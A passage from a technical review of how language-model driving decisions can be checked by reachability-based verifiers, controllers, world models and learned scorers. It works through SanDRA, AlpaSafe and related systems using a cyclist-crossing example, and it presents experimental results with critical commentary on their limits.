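The ratings are presented as preferences, not as probabilities of success, and neither experiment checks whether actions rated 0.9 turn out well 90% of the time. The ratings also aren't comparable between models. The average gap between the first and second choice was 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which drove worse. A rule such as "act if the first choice leads by 0.2" would therefore let the weaker model act more often.

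GPT-4o took 4.7 seconds on average to answer, more than twice the two-second interval between decisions, and the simulator paused while it ran. A small model trained on 626 of the system's decisions answers in about 0.15 seconds because it names three manoeuvres without writing out any reasoning. On the hard test set, the small model scored almost as well as the full system when other drivers reacted (77.26 against 78.13), but much worse when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements (67.89 against 77.39).

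### When to defer

A human can correct a bad decision only if the system hands it over. Doula and colleagues show that SafePath's handover rate can be tuned, and at one threshold no case went to a human. Safety at that setting depends entirely on the filter and the risk estimate. A lower threshold sends more cases to the human, but any reported safety gain then depends partly on a person who may not be able to take over in time.

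The useful measurements at each confidence threshold are the share of decisions handed to a human and the error rate among those the system keeps. Suppose a selector is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and hands over the 300 in which it is least confident. If those 300 include 60 of the errors, the error rate in the remaining 700 falls from 10% to 5.7%. If they include only 30, the error rate stays at 10%, which is no better than handing over 300 cases at random. The second result is likely for errors caused by a cyclist missing from the prompt, because nothing in the prompt would lower the model's confidence in those cases.

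Low confidence doesn't always call for a handover. If two safe candidates brake at 4 and 4.5 m/s² and the model gives each a confidence of 0.45, the car can drive either. KnowNo has a version for such cases that aims to keep at least one acceptable option in its prediction set, but someone still has to specify which options are acceptable.

The vehicle's response should depend on why the model is unsure, which a single confidence number doesn't show. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026) have GPT-5.4-mini give each instruction to a household robot three separate scores before any planning: how ambiguous it is, whether it mentions things that don't exist, and whether it contradicts the map. The robot then carries out the instruction, asks for clarification or refuses.

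Their arithmetic shows that a weighted total can hide a high score for one risk, so the scores should stay separate. An instruction to go to a piano, in a home without one, might score 0.9 for a missing object and zero for the other two risks. The weighted total is only 0.36, so the robot would just ask for clarification. A separate limit of 0.8 on the missing-object score makes the robot refuse. All three scores are a language model's statements about its own input, so they need the same checking as any other stated confidence.

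A selector could distinguish between similar reasons for deferring, since each needs a different response. If the cyclist's motion is missing from the prompt, asking the model again won't help, so the system should look for the data or slow down. If two candidate trajectories are close and one of them is dangerous, a risk calculation can distinguish them. If no candidate is acceptable, the car needs a trajectory from another source.

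Engineers can also calibrate a physical quantity instead of the model's letters. *CoCoNav* (Guo, 2026) does this for a robot that walks through crowds. The planner generates a trajectory, and a separate step checks both the trajectory and emergency manoeuvres against calibrated bounds before the robot moves. In simulation and on a four-legged robot, the method balanced collision avoidance, task success and efficiency better than the alternatives tested.

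For the cyclist, engineers could measure the error of two-second predictions in 99 earlier cases and use the 90th smallest error as the radius of a circle around the predicted position. If the radius is 2.5 m and the cyclist is predicted to stop at (2, 20), the circle reaches past the car's line. A enters the circle and fails, while B stays clear. The check applies to the path the car will drive, and it rejects A even though the predictor missed the crossing. But the radius, too, is calculated from all cyclists together. If most of the 99 rode predictably and the 90th smallest error was 0.5 m, the circle would end 1.5 m from the car's line and A would pass.

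## Verifying a choice with vehicle physics and traffic rules

The calibrated circle around the cyclist is based on how earlier cyclists rode. A verifier can instead start from the cyclist's physical limits and the traffic rules. It takes the chosen trajectory, the detected road users and a map, and accepts or rejects the trajectory before the vehicle drives it. The language model's confidence and written reasons don't affect the result.

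### What a verifier checks

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists six conditions for a safe trajectory. Perception must have recognised every object correctly, and the vehicle must never cause a collision. The trajectory must also match the vehicle's real position and heading, stay within the tyres' grip, suit the vehicle's size and dynamics, and obey the traffic rules. A program can test most of these conditions with simple geometry and physics, but it can't confirm that perception found everything, because it uses the same list of objects as the planner.

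*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses two verifiers. One checks whether a trajectory stays within the vehicle's motion limits and follows the traffic rules, so it would reject candidate D for braking harder than the tyres allow. The other checks for collisions with other road users under worst-case assumptions.

Engineers can't do all this checking before the vehicle goes on sale. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate that ten surrounding road users and five lanes allow about 10⁸² distinct situations, even if each quantity can take only 20 values. They therefore verify each trajectory during the drive, in a layer between the planner and the controller. The layer needs only the planned trajectories and the detected objects, so engineers can replace the planner without certifying the new one. The same would hold for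 a language model that selects trajectories.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) paired a verifier with a planner that had no information about other road users, and tested them on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The vehicle still executed only safe trajectories. A poor selector checked by such a verifier would make the car slow or awkward, but would not make it cause a crash as long as the verifier's assumptions held.

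Few systems that drive with a language model have checked its choices against vehicle physics and traffic rules. Lin and colleagues found that earlier systems mostly left the model's decisions unverified or relied on hand-written rules, risk measures or a second language model. A second model that reads the same prompt can make the same mistake, such as overlooking a cyclist.

### One predicted future or every reachable position

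To check for collisions, a verifier needs future positions for the other road users. The simplest method is to predict their most likely movements and check whether the vehicle's trajectory would collide with any of them. A passes this check only if the cyclist is predicted to stop, while B passes either way. Pek and colleagues point out that a trajectory checked this way is safe only if everyone moves as predicted.

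Reachability analysis replaces the prediction with a reachable set, which contains every state a road user could be in at a given time under stated limits on its motion. The verifier works out the area $O_{\text{others}}(t)$ that the other road users could occupy at time $t$. It also works out the area $O_{\text{ego}}(t)$ that the ego vehicle could occupy while following the trajectory, with an allowance for sensor noise and imperfect control. It accepts the trajectory if

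$$O_{\text{ego}}(t) \cap O_{\text{others}}(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T$$

The two areas must never overlap at the same moment. Exact areas are usually too hard to compute, so programs use slightly larger ones that are certain to contain them. Enlarging the cyclist's area can make a program reject a safe trajectory, but it can't make the program miss a collision.

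Suppose the verifier assumes only that the cyclist rides at up to 3 m/s, in any direction:

| Time | Distance the cyclist could cover | A's distance from the cyclist's present position | B's distance from the cyclist's present position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.0 m | 10.8 m | 12.6 m |
| 2 s | 6.0 m | 4.0 m | 8.9 m |
| 2.5 s | 7.5 m | 6.4 m | 8.5 m |

After two seconds, A is inside the area the cyclist could reach, so the verifier rejects it regardless of the predictor's output. B stays outside that area until the car stops at 2.5 seconds. The cyclist could reach it about a third of a second later, but the car would already be stationary. Researchers call such a trajectory passively safe, meaning that the car is at a standstill in any collision.

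This check doesn't use probabilities. Althoff and Magdici explain in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that a probabilistic prediction can estimate the risk of a collision but can't prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. The drawback is that the verifier treats a 60% chance of crossing the same as a 0.1% chance.

A verifier that considered only physical limits would often reject every trajectory. Pek and colleagues let other vehicles accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in their tests. At that rate the oncoming car could cover 50 m in 2.5 seconds, and if it could also swerve into the ego vehicle's lane, it could hit B just before B stopped. Their verifier therefore assumes that other drivers follow certain traffic rules: they don't reverse in a lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or move into a lane meant for the opposite direction. With these assumptions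 the oncoming car stays in its own lane, so B passes and C fails.

CommonRoad's SPOT, a tool for computing such sets, drops these assumptions for any road user who breaks one. If an oncoming car drifts over the centre line, SPOT enlarges the area the car could occupy, which leaves the ego vehicle less room. Researchers call the resulting standard legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

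### Writing rules and manoeuvres as formulas

A verifier can't test "keep a safe distance" until the phrase has an exact meaning. Lin and colleagues do this with a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ means $\varphi$ holds at every step of the plan, $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ means it holds at some step, and $\mathbf{FG}\varphi$ means it holds from some step until the end.

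SanDRA, their system, expresses the model's possible actions in the same notation, with $a$ for acceleration in m/s²:

| Action | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep speed | $\mathbf{G}(\lvert a \rvert \le 0.2)$ |
| Accelerate | $\mathbf{G}(a > 0.2)$ |
| Decelerate | $\mathbf{G}(a < -0.2)$ |
| Stop | $\mathbf{FG}(\text{at a standstill})$ |
| Stay in lane | $\mathbf{G}(\text{in the current lane})$ |
| Change lane | $\mathbf{FG}(\text{in the lane to the left, or right})$ |

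For the traffic rules, they use a German law that requires enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Their formula for that distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{front}}^2}{2b_{\text{front}}} + v\,t_d$$

where $v$ and $v_{\text{front}}$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, $b$ and $b_{\text{front}}$ are their hardest braking, and $t_d$ is the ego vehicle's reaction time. With their settings of 6 m/s², 12 m/s² and 0.4 seconds, two cars at 10 m/s need a gap of 8.2 m, and two at 30 m/s need 49.5 m. The rule then reads: at every step, if a vehicle is ahead in the lane, the gap exceeds $d_{\text{safe}}$. Ordinary tyres can't brake at 12 m/s², so the assumption about the front car makes the required gap larger than necessary.

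Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, also derives safe distances from speeds, response times and braking limits. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation between two vehicles is dangerous under RSS only if both the lengthways and the sideways distance are too short. A car alongside in the next lane is therefore acceptable if it keeps its sideways distance. *DriveMCP* (2026), a driver-assistance prototype built around a language model, uses RSS and time-to-collision checks but explicitly doesn't present them as a certified safety mechanism.

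### How SanDRA filters the model's choices

SanDRA makes each decision in five steps:

1. A program describes the scene in text. It gives the road, the weather and the ego vehicle's state, then the lane, distance, speed and time to collision of each nearby road user.
2. The language model ranks its three best pairs of actions. Each pair combines one speed action with one lane action, so there are at most 12. The program has already removed any that the road rules out, such as moving right when no lane exists there.
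3. The program joins the formulas for the two actions and adds the traffic rules.
4. Reachability analysis computes the states the ego vehicle could be in at each step while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding the areas others may occupy. If no state is left at some step, the program rejects the pair.
5. The system takes the highest-ranked pair that passes, and a planner can then look for a trajectory within the remaining states. If no pair passes, the system uses a fallback.

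In one example, the ego vehicle was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s, with traffic lights ahead, and the passenger had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right lane first, moving right at a steady speed second, and slowing down in the current lane third. The program rejected accelerating because the vehicle ahead left no free states after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the steady lane change, then accepted slowing down. The passenger's request influenced the ranking but did not stop the program from rejecting the unsafe manoeuvres.

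Adding the traffic rules to the same example removed the third option too. The car was going too fast to keep the required distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The two rules conflicted, so the system used its fallback. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues suggest that designers could rank the rules, for example by putting clearance to pedestrians first, then staying in lane, then the speed limit.

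Only a rejection in step 4 is conclusive. The program models the ego vehicle as a single point with limited acceleration and computes a set of reachable states that is larger than the true one. If even this larger set is empty, the manoeuvre can't be executed safely. If it isn't empty, a real car may still be unable to reach the states in it, so the planner has to find a drivable trajectory to complete the proof. Pek and colleagues avoid this problem by checking one specific trajectory.

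### SanDRA's results

Lin and colleagues ran open-loop tests on 800 scenes from MONA, a set of recorded urban drives. They checked each manoeuvre against the recorded movements of the other road users. They left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded drivers broke them.

About one in ten first choices failed the check. The first choice passed in 90.5% of cases where the car stayed in its lane, 83.9% of lane changes to the left and 74.3% of lane changes to the right. Cases where the car stayed in its lane made up over 98% of the recordings. When the system could also try the second and third choices, it found one that passed in 99.8% of scenes on average. After extra training on recorded highway drives, the models' first choices passed more than 99% of the time.

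Writing the traffic rules into the prompt made little difference, so Lin and colleagues rely on the verifier to enforce them. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. Skipping the language model and checking all 12 pairs in random order was also faster than querying it.

The closed-loop tests ran in Highway-env at three combinations of lanes and traffic density, with 30 runs of six seconds at each. The comparison system was DiLu, a language-model driver that can store and reuse past experience. The distances and fallback shares below are averages over the three traffic settings, and the distances count only runs without a collision:

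| System | Runs without a collision | Distance travelled | Time steps on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 67 of 90 | 105 m | – |
| SanDRA, one predicted future | 72 of 90 | 102 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, one predicted future and traffic rules | 89 of 90 | 75 m | 25% |
| SanDRA, every reachable position | 90 of 90 | 96 m | 6% |
| SanDRA, every reachable position and traffic rules | 90 of 90 | 76 m | 26% |

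Checking against a single predicted future helped little. In the lightest traffic, 25 of 30 runs were free of collisions with this check, compared with 28 for DiLu. The predictor kept every vehicle at its current velocity, so it missed sudden braking, and a better predictor would probably have narrowed the gap. Checking every reachable position prevented collisions in all 90 runs, but each run lasted only six seconds, for a total of nine minutes of driving.

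Even the strictest version avoided collisions and obeyed all three traffic rules in only 20 or 21 of the 30 time steps per run, compared with 8 to 12 for DiLu. Most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the one ahead, so the verified system had to brake before it could comply.

None of the versions ranked the manoeuvres at random or by a fixed rule, so the experiment doesn't show what the language model's ranking adds once a verifier is in place. It is still good evidence for the verifier, though only within a simple simulator.

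### A controller as the verifier

A model predictive controller, the type used in LanguageMPC, can also act as a verifier. If it can't find a sequence of actions that satisfies its constraints, the system can treat the requested manoeuvre as unsafe. Wang, Jiao and colleagues built a system that works this way in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2023).

GPT-4 reads a description of the surrounding cars' relative positions and speeds, times to collision and predicted intentions, then picks the left, middle or right lane. The controller then looks for actions that take the car as far forward as possible with smooth control. These actions must obey the vehicle model, keep the car on the road and in the chosen lane, and leave a minimum gap $L$ to other cars in that lane. If the controller finds such actions, the car executes them. Otherwise, the system tells GPT-4 that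 its lane was infeasible and asks for another. If no lane works, the system switches to a failsafe mode.

The predictor gives an interval for each car's future position, such as 40 to 44 m ahead, instead of a single point. Wang and colleagues assume that the true position always lies inside the interval. The check is therefore stricter than one that uses a single predicted future, but it covers every possible movement only if the intervals are wide enough.

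The printed constraint keeps the ego vehicle at least $L$ from each end of the interval but doesn't require it to stay outside the interval. If the interval runs from 40 to 52 m and $L$ is 5 m, a position of 46 m satisfies both conditions, even though the other car could be there. An engineer who copies the design should exclude the whole interval.

A search can fail even when the manoeuvre is safe. Wang and colleagues report that the problem was often infeasible when the controller had to choose the lane itself. But any solution in a fixed lane would also be a solution when the controller is free to choose the lane, so the solver had probably missed some. A verifier that makes this mistake rejects safe manoeuvres, which delays the vehicle but doesn't let a dangerous manoeuvre through.

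In Highway-env, on a one-way road with three lanes, the system had no collisions over five runs, with 1,500 control steps and more than 300 decisions by the model. DriveLikeAHuman, an earlier language-model driver with a simpler safety rule, collided in four of its five runs, and a failed call to the language model spoiled the fifth. The verified car also drove faster, averaging 34.3 m/s compared with 31.9 m/s for DriveLikeAHuman. In a second experiment, with 17 simulated lane changes and more guidance for the model, the system again had no collisions, while DriveLikeAHuman collided in 47.1% of them.

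Part of the improvement probably came from better control rather than from the verifier, because DriveLikeAHuman had a basic controller that ignored vehicle dynamics. Five runs on a simulated highway are also too few to estimate a low collision rate.

### What "provably safe" depends on

A proof of safety applies to the situation in the verifier's model. Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated the method on a real vehicle in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, and state that the guarantee holds for the uncertainties and behaviours they modelled. If the road differs from the model, the car can crash even though the calculation is correct.

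If perception misses the cyclist, the verifier has no reachable set for the cyclist to compare with A and will accept A. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, add sets for road users who may be hidden, for example behind a parked van. These sets cover road users in areas the sensors can't see, but not a cyclist in plain view whom the software fails to recognise. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this weakness with a second monitor, in which a VLM judges each trajectory from the front camera image instead of the object list.

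The limits assumed for other road users matter just as much. B passes the worst-case check only if the cyclist can't exceed 3.4 m/s, and many cyclists ride faster than that. In their tests, Pek and colleagues limit pedestrians to an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². A person who steps off the kerb and reaches a walking speed of 1.4 m/s within a second accelerates at more than twice that limit, so their proof would not cover that person.

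The vehicle model must match the actual car and road conditions. SanDRA's settings allow the ego vehicle to brake at 6 m/s², but on the wet road considered earlier, with a grip of 0.4, it could brake at only 3.9 m/s². A manoeuvre could then pass the check because the program assumes the car can brake harder than it can.

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, compute a robot's reachable sets from its recorded movements instead of writing a vehicle model. Their method assumes that the recordings cover the robot's possible states and actions closely enough, that obstacles stand still, and that the robot senses all of them instantly. It would need to be extended to handle a moving cyclist.

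Finally, the verifier enforces only the rules that someone has encoded. SanDRA's tests used three rules, which covered following distance, abrupt braking and speed limits. A manoeuvre could satisfy all of them and still run a red light. An encoded rule can also fail if its input is wrong. *GuardAD* (2026), which revises unsafe actions by driving models, activates its rules from conditions such as "solid red light" that it derives from perception. If perception misclassifies a red light as green, GuardAD will apply the wrong rule.

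If every assumption holds, legal safety guarantees that the ego vehicle doesn't cause a collision. Another driver who breaks a rule can still hit it, and people can get hurt.

### The objection that worst-case checks are too cautious

A reachable set grows with time. After five seconds, a cyclist limited to 3 m/s could be anywhere within 15 m, which covers the full width of most streets. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early systems that assumed the worst about hidden areas, such as an infinitely long vehicle emerging at maximum speed. It argues that this makes driving inefficient and can cause deadlocks in dense traffic. Such caution can even be dangerous, because other drivers can't predict what the car will do.

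The main reply is to verify only a short stretch of the plan. In Pek and colleagues' framework, the planner may base its long-term plan on ordinary predictions. The verifier checks the first part of that plan, followed by a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. At the next planning step it checks a new combination, and if no new combination passes, the car carries out the safe manoeuvre that was already verified. Many long-term plans that fail at first soon pass, because new measurements show what the other road users are doing.

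Comfort limits how short the stretch can be. Braking at 4 m/s² stops the ego vehicle in 2.5 seconds, during which the cyclist could cover 7.5 m. Braking at 2 m/s² is gentler but takes five seconds and 25 m, which would carry the car past the cyclist's line. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) warns that if the emergency manoeuvre is too comfortable, the verifier has to predict further ahead, the sets grow and the car becomes overcautious.

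More realistic limits also shrink the sets. It is crude to assume that the cyclist can instantly turn and ride towards the car at 3 m/s. Suppose the verifier instead assumes that the cyclist can change velocity by at most 2 m/s each second. When B stops, the cyclist could then be up to 6.25 m from where a steady crossing would have taken them. B is 7.6 m from that point, so it passes. It passes even if the cyclist could reach 5 m/s, while the cruder check would reject it at that speed. A still fails, because a cyclist who crosses steadily would ride straight to it.

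Three other methods also allow more trajectories without giving up the safety proof, but each adds assumptions or computation that can go wrong. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, shrink the predicted occupancy sets by accounting for how road users affect one another's movements. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* narrows down where a hidden road user could be as the ego vehicle moves and sees more. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, produce a quick, cautious result first and refine it while computing time remains.

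In SanDRA's results, the checks reduced the distance travelled. In the lightest traffic, checking every reachable position reduced it only from DiLu's 116.5 m to 113.6 m, but on the busy five-lane road it fell from 102.4 m to 86.4 m. Enforcing the traffic rules had a larger effect, cutting the distance in the lightest traffic to 85.6 m, largely because the runs began with gaps that were already too short. The comparison favours DiLu somewhat, because it leaves out the runs in which DiLu crashed.

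The language model can also be the part that makes the car too cautious. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested language models that drove a simulated car on their own, with a prompt that put safety first. The models often slowed down or did nothing and almost never changed lanes, and the fastest configuration had the lowest success rate. When a verified car drives too slowly, engineers should look at the model's rankings as well as the verifier's rejections, because relaxing the verifier would not help if the model ranked braking first on a clear road.

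## Checking candidates with learned predictions of their outcome

Reachability analysis can show that a collision is possible, but not how likely it is. To estimate the likelihood, designers train a component to predict what would happen if the vehicle followed each candidate trajectory. The component may simulate the next few seconds in a learned model of traffic, score each candidate directly, or use a vision-language model to judge the candidate against the camera image. These predictions are learned from training data rather than proven, so they can be wrong without warning.

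### Simulating candidates in a world model

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. It predicts the next state, then predicts the following state from that one, and so on, producing a sequence called a rollout. A program can generate a rollout for each candidate trajectory and compare how close each trajectory would bring the car to a cyclist.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reason–Imagine–Act*, placed a world model between a language model and the controls of a car in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator. The language model, DeepSeek V3.2, picks one of seven manoeuvres, such as slowing down or changing to the left lane. Most manoeuvres come in three strengths. The world model simulates one second of each version, and a program gives each rollout a penalty:

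$$C = 100\cdot\mathbf{1}[d_{\min}<3] + \max(0,\ 8-d_{\min})^2 + C_{\text{lane}}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest predicted distance to another road user, in metres. The first term adds 100 points if that distance falls below 3 m, and $C_{\text{lane}}$ grows if the car strays too far sideways. The car drives the version with the lowest penalty, and the next prompt to the language model includes what happened.

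The program compares only versions of the manoeuvre that the language model picked. If the model picks "speed up", every version speeds up, and only a separate set of emergency rules can make the car brake.

One second is also a short time to look ahead. In the cyclist example, A is 10.2 m from the crossing cyclist after one second, and B is 12.2 m away. Both distances exceed 8 m, so both candidates get a penalty of zero, although A will hit the cyclist a second later. The car repeats the check as it drives, and at 10 m/s A's penalty would start after about 0.2 seconds, early enough to brake. But at 20 m/s, the penalty for approaching a stationary obstacle starts only when the car is 28 m away, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes 50 m.

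The researchers ran 1,000 trips with each system:

| System | Trips with a collision | Trips that arrived | Hard braking events per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model and world model | 0.20% | 51.10% | 24.6 |
| Language model without the world model | 0.40% | 30.20% | 207.4 |
| CARLA's built-in traffic controller | 16.00% | 13.40% | 33.8 |
| MADA, an earlier language-model driver | 53.00% | 22.40% | 289.4 |

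The collision rates come from two trips with the world model and four without, so the difference could easily be chance. The world model had a clearer effect on how often the car reached its destination, which increased, and on hard braking, which fell sharply. It seems mainly to have made a cautious car less hesitant. The rollouts may not explain all of the improvement, because removing the world model also removed risk information that the low-level controller used to choose its following distance and speed.

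The collision rate was low with the world model, but almost half of the trips still didn't reach their destination. Stop-sign violations also rose from 0.01 to 0.09 per trip. The simulator gave all the systems exact information about the scene, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when perception misses a cyclist.

### Scoring candidates with a small network

A scoring head is a small network that rates a candidate trajectory using features the planner has already computed. It is fast because it doesn't simulate the candidate's future, but it has to learn how trajectories lead to consequences from examples whose outcomes a simulator has calculated.

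*DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such scorer usually ranked better trajectories near the top but did not reliably rank the best one first. On NAVSIM, the benchmark built from recorded drives, the trajectory it ranked first averaged 91.9 out of 100. Always choosing the best of its top four would have raised the average to 94.5, and the best of its top 256 to 98.7.

The researchers blame the training examples. Most of the thousands of stored trajectories are obviously wrong for any given scene, so the network is trained mostly on rejecting those and rarely on separating two similar paths when only one is safe. The researchers add a second network that learns to rank the first one's shortlist. They also rotate the camera views during training to simulate more turns, because only 8% of the human drives turned by more than 30 degrees. The full system scored 93.5.

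Even a perfect scorer inherits the priorities of the score it predicts. The NAVSIM score is

$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5\,\text{progress} + 5\,\text{time to collision} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{12}$$

with each quantity between 0 and 1. An at-fault collision can reduce the score to zero, but a safe trajectory that makes little progress also loses points. Suppose A covers 40 m in four seconds and earns full marks if the cyclist stops. B covers 12.5 m, so with progress measured against A's it scores 0.71. A scorer that maximised the expected score would choose A whenever the chance of a collision was below about 29%, which is far too high a risk for a real car.

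### A safety gate that removes very little

A safety gate removes candidates with a high predicted risk before the scorer ranks the rest. *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a gate to DrivoR, a planner that generates 64 trajectories for each scene. DrivoR's choices averaged 93.67 on NAVSIM, while the best available trajectories averaged 99.21.

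The gate predicts each candidate's chance of colliding and of leaving the road, and removes the candidate if either exceeds 0.95. The system ranks the rest by a weighted sum of six predicted qualities, including collision avoidance, progress and comfort. In the full version, a VLM processes the front camera image, and another network uses the VLM's output to set the weights for that scene.

| Version | Overall score | Collision avoidance | Staying on the road | Progress |
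|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 |
| With the safety gate | 93.9 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 91.1 |
| With further training of the generator | 94.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 91.3 |
| With weights set using the VLM | 94.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 91.6 |

The gate raised the overall score by 0.2 points, almost entirely by improving the progress score. Its high threshold helps explain why it did so little for safety. If it correctly gave A a 60% chance of a collision, A would still pass. The ranking might then reject A, but it uses a weighted sum, so good progress can make up for a poor collision score. The VLM added another 0.2 points and took about 195 of the system's 297 milliseconds.

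With extra simulated training data, the system reached 94.9, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8. The humans lost points almost entirely on progress, where they scored 87.5 and the system 92.9. On collision avoidance, the humans scored 100 and the system 98.9, so its higher overall score doesn't mean it drives more safely than a human.

He and colleagues also show why scoring gets harder as the list grows. Suppose the best candidate is better than each of $K-1$ rivals by the same margin $\gamma$, and the scorer makes an independent random error on every candidate. The chance of picking the best one is

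$$P_K = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\epsilon + \gamma)^{K-1}\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error on the best candidate and $F(x)$ is the chance that a rival's error is below $x$. Each extra rival is another chance for an error to put the wrong candidate first. As a rough illustration, if the best candidate independently beat each rival 95% of the time, it would come first 70% of the time among eight candidates but only 4% of the time among 64. Real errors aren't independent, and picking a rival that is nearly as good costs little, but a longer list still gives the scorer more chances to be wrong.

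### AlpaSafe and Alpamayo's default choice

Alpamayo-1.5 is a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters. For each decision in these tests, it generates eight lines of reasoning and turns each into a trajectory. The reference driving program then executes the first trajectory. All eight are random samples from the same model, so there is no reason to expect the first to be better than the rest.

*AlpaSafe* replaces this default with a trained selector with 1.7 million parameters. Alpamayo computes a list of 4,096 numbers for each token in its prompt, which contains images, recent motion and text. The selector uses the last token's list as a summary of the scene. It combines this summary with each candidate trajectory to predict the trajectory's collision risk, its off-road risk and a score relative to the other candidates. Choosing among eight candidates takes 0.75 milliseconds, while simulating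 one of them takes about 111 seconds.

To train and test the selector, the researchers took 525 scenes from AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator, and three moments in each scene. They simulated all eight candidates at every moment, which gave 12,600 outcomes. The car had an at-fault collision in 289 of these and left the road in 496. An outcome with either event scored zero, and any other outcome was scored by the car's progress along its route. The researchers tested the selector only on scenes left out of its training.

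The selector first removes any candidate that another one beats on predicted risk. To beat a candidate, the other must be no worse on either risk and better on at least one. The selector then drives the remaining candidate with the highest relative score. With invented risks for the cyclist example, the rule works like this:

| Candidate | Collision risk | Off-road risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
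| A | 60% | 0.5% | kept |
| B | 1% | 1% | kept |
| C | 95% | 3% | removed, because A and B are both better on both risks |

A stays on the list despite its high collision risk because its off-road risk is half a percentage point below B's. The rule has no upper limit on risk, so only the relative score can still stop the car from following A. The rule also removes a very safe candidate if another has slightly lower collision and off-road risks. On average, 2.2 of the eight candidates remained. According to the paper, the risk outputs are for comparing candidates and should not be read as calibrated probabilities, and passing the rule doesn't guarantee safety.

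In the results below, regret is the score of the best available candidate minus the score of the one selected, so lower is better:

| Method | Average regret | Picked a best candidate | Collision or off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo's first candidate | 0.0611 | 23.9% | 6.41% |
| Random candidate | 0.0586 | 23.8% | 6.10% |
| Learned selector | 0.0512 | 34.8% | 4.93% |
| Selector without scene information | 0.0536 | 34.5% | 5.65% |
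| Selector with all 3,086 tokens | 0.0494 | 35.9% | 5.35% |

(The last two event rates follow from the differences in the paper. Random choice finds a best candidate more than one time in eight because several candidates often tie.)

The learned selector reduced collisions and road departures from about 101 with Alpamayo's default to about 78, in 1,575 decisions. It removed only about 16% of the default's regret, so most of the potential improvement remains. The paper doesn't report how many of the 78 decisions had a safe alternative.

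### A selector that cannot see the scene

The version without scene information receives only the trajectories, with zeros in place of the scene summary. It still reduced regret relative to the default by about three-quarters as much as the full selector did, probably because the trajectories themselves help predict the outcome. Some shapes and speeds may be riskier in any scene, and Alpamayo had already used the scene to generate the trajectories.

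Scene information made a clearer difference to safety. Without it, the rate of collisions or road departures rose by 0.72 percentage points. Collisions accounted for most of the increase, rising by 0.66 points. The 95% intervals for both increases excluded zero, while those for the differences in regret and in picking a best candidate did not. An engineer who looked only at regret might conclude that the selector didn't need scene information, and so accept more collisions.

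More scene data didn't make the selector safer either. With all 3,086 tokens, its regret was slightly lower than with one token, but its collision rate was 0.57 points higher.

*AlpaSafe* describes these comparisons as exploratory. It adopted the rule for removing candidates after analysing outcomes from the same scenes, so the rule may suit those scenes better than new ones. It also made many comparisons without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive. Another 35 unused scenes could provide a small independent test. The study chose among stored outcomes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the selector made every decision during a drive and its choices changed the scenes it faced next.

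### Vision-language models as critics

A critic is a model that evaluates a proposed trajectory. *MindDrive* (Sun et al.) combines a critic with a world model, which predicts the scene two and four seconds ahead for different movements of the car. The planner uses these predictions to generate candidates. The critic, a VLM with about a billion parameters, takes the candidates and the current and predicted scene features as input.

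The basic system scored 84.1 on NAVSIM. Adding the world model and its trajectory generator raised the score to 86.6, adding only the critic raised it to 87.7, and adding both raised it to 88.9. On a set of rare, high-risk scenes, removing the VLM from the evaluator lowered the score from 67.5 to 64.5.

That second comparison contains an error. Without the VLM, the reported score for staying on the road is 61.0, and the reported overall score is higher, which the NAVSIM formula does not allow. The overall drop may still be right, but the apparent 14.6-point gain in staying on the road is unreliable.

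In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate VLM, also with a billion parameters, to assess trajectories. It takes the front camera image, the car's motion, the navigation instruction and one trajectory, and writes its reasoning before its scores. It judged collisions correctly in 80.6% of test cases, compared with 29.6% to 64.2% for general VLMs without this training. Its accuracy fell to 71.3% when its training data contained no written reasoning.

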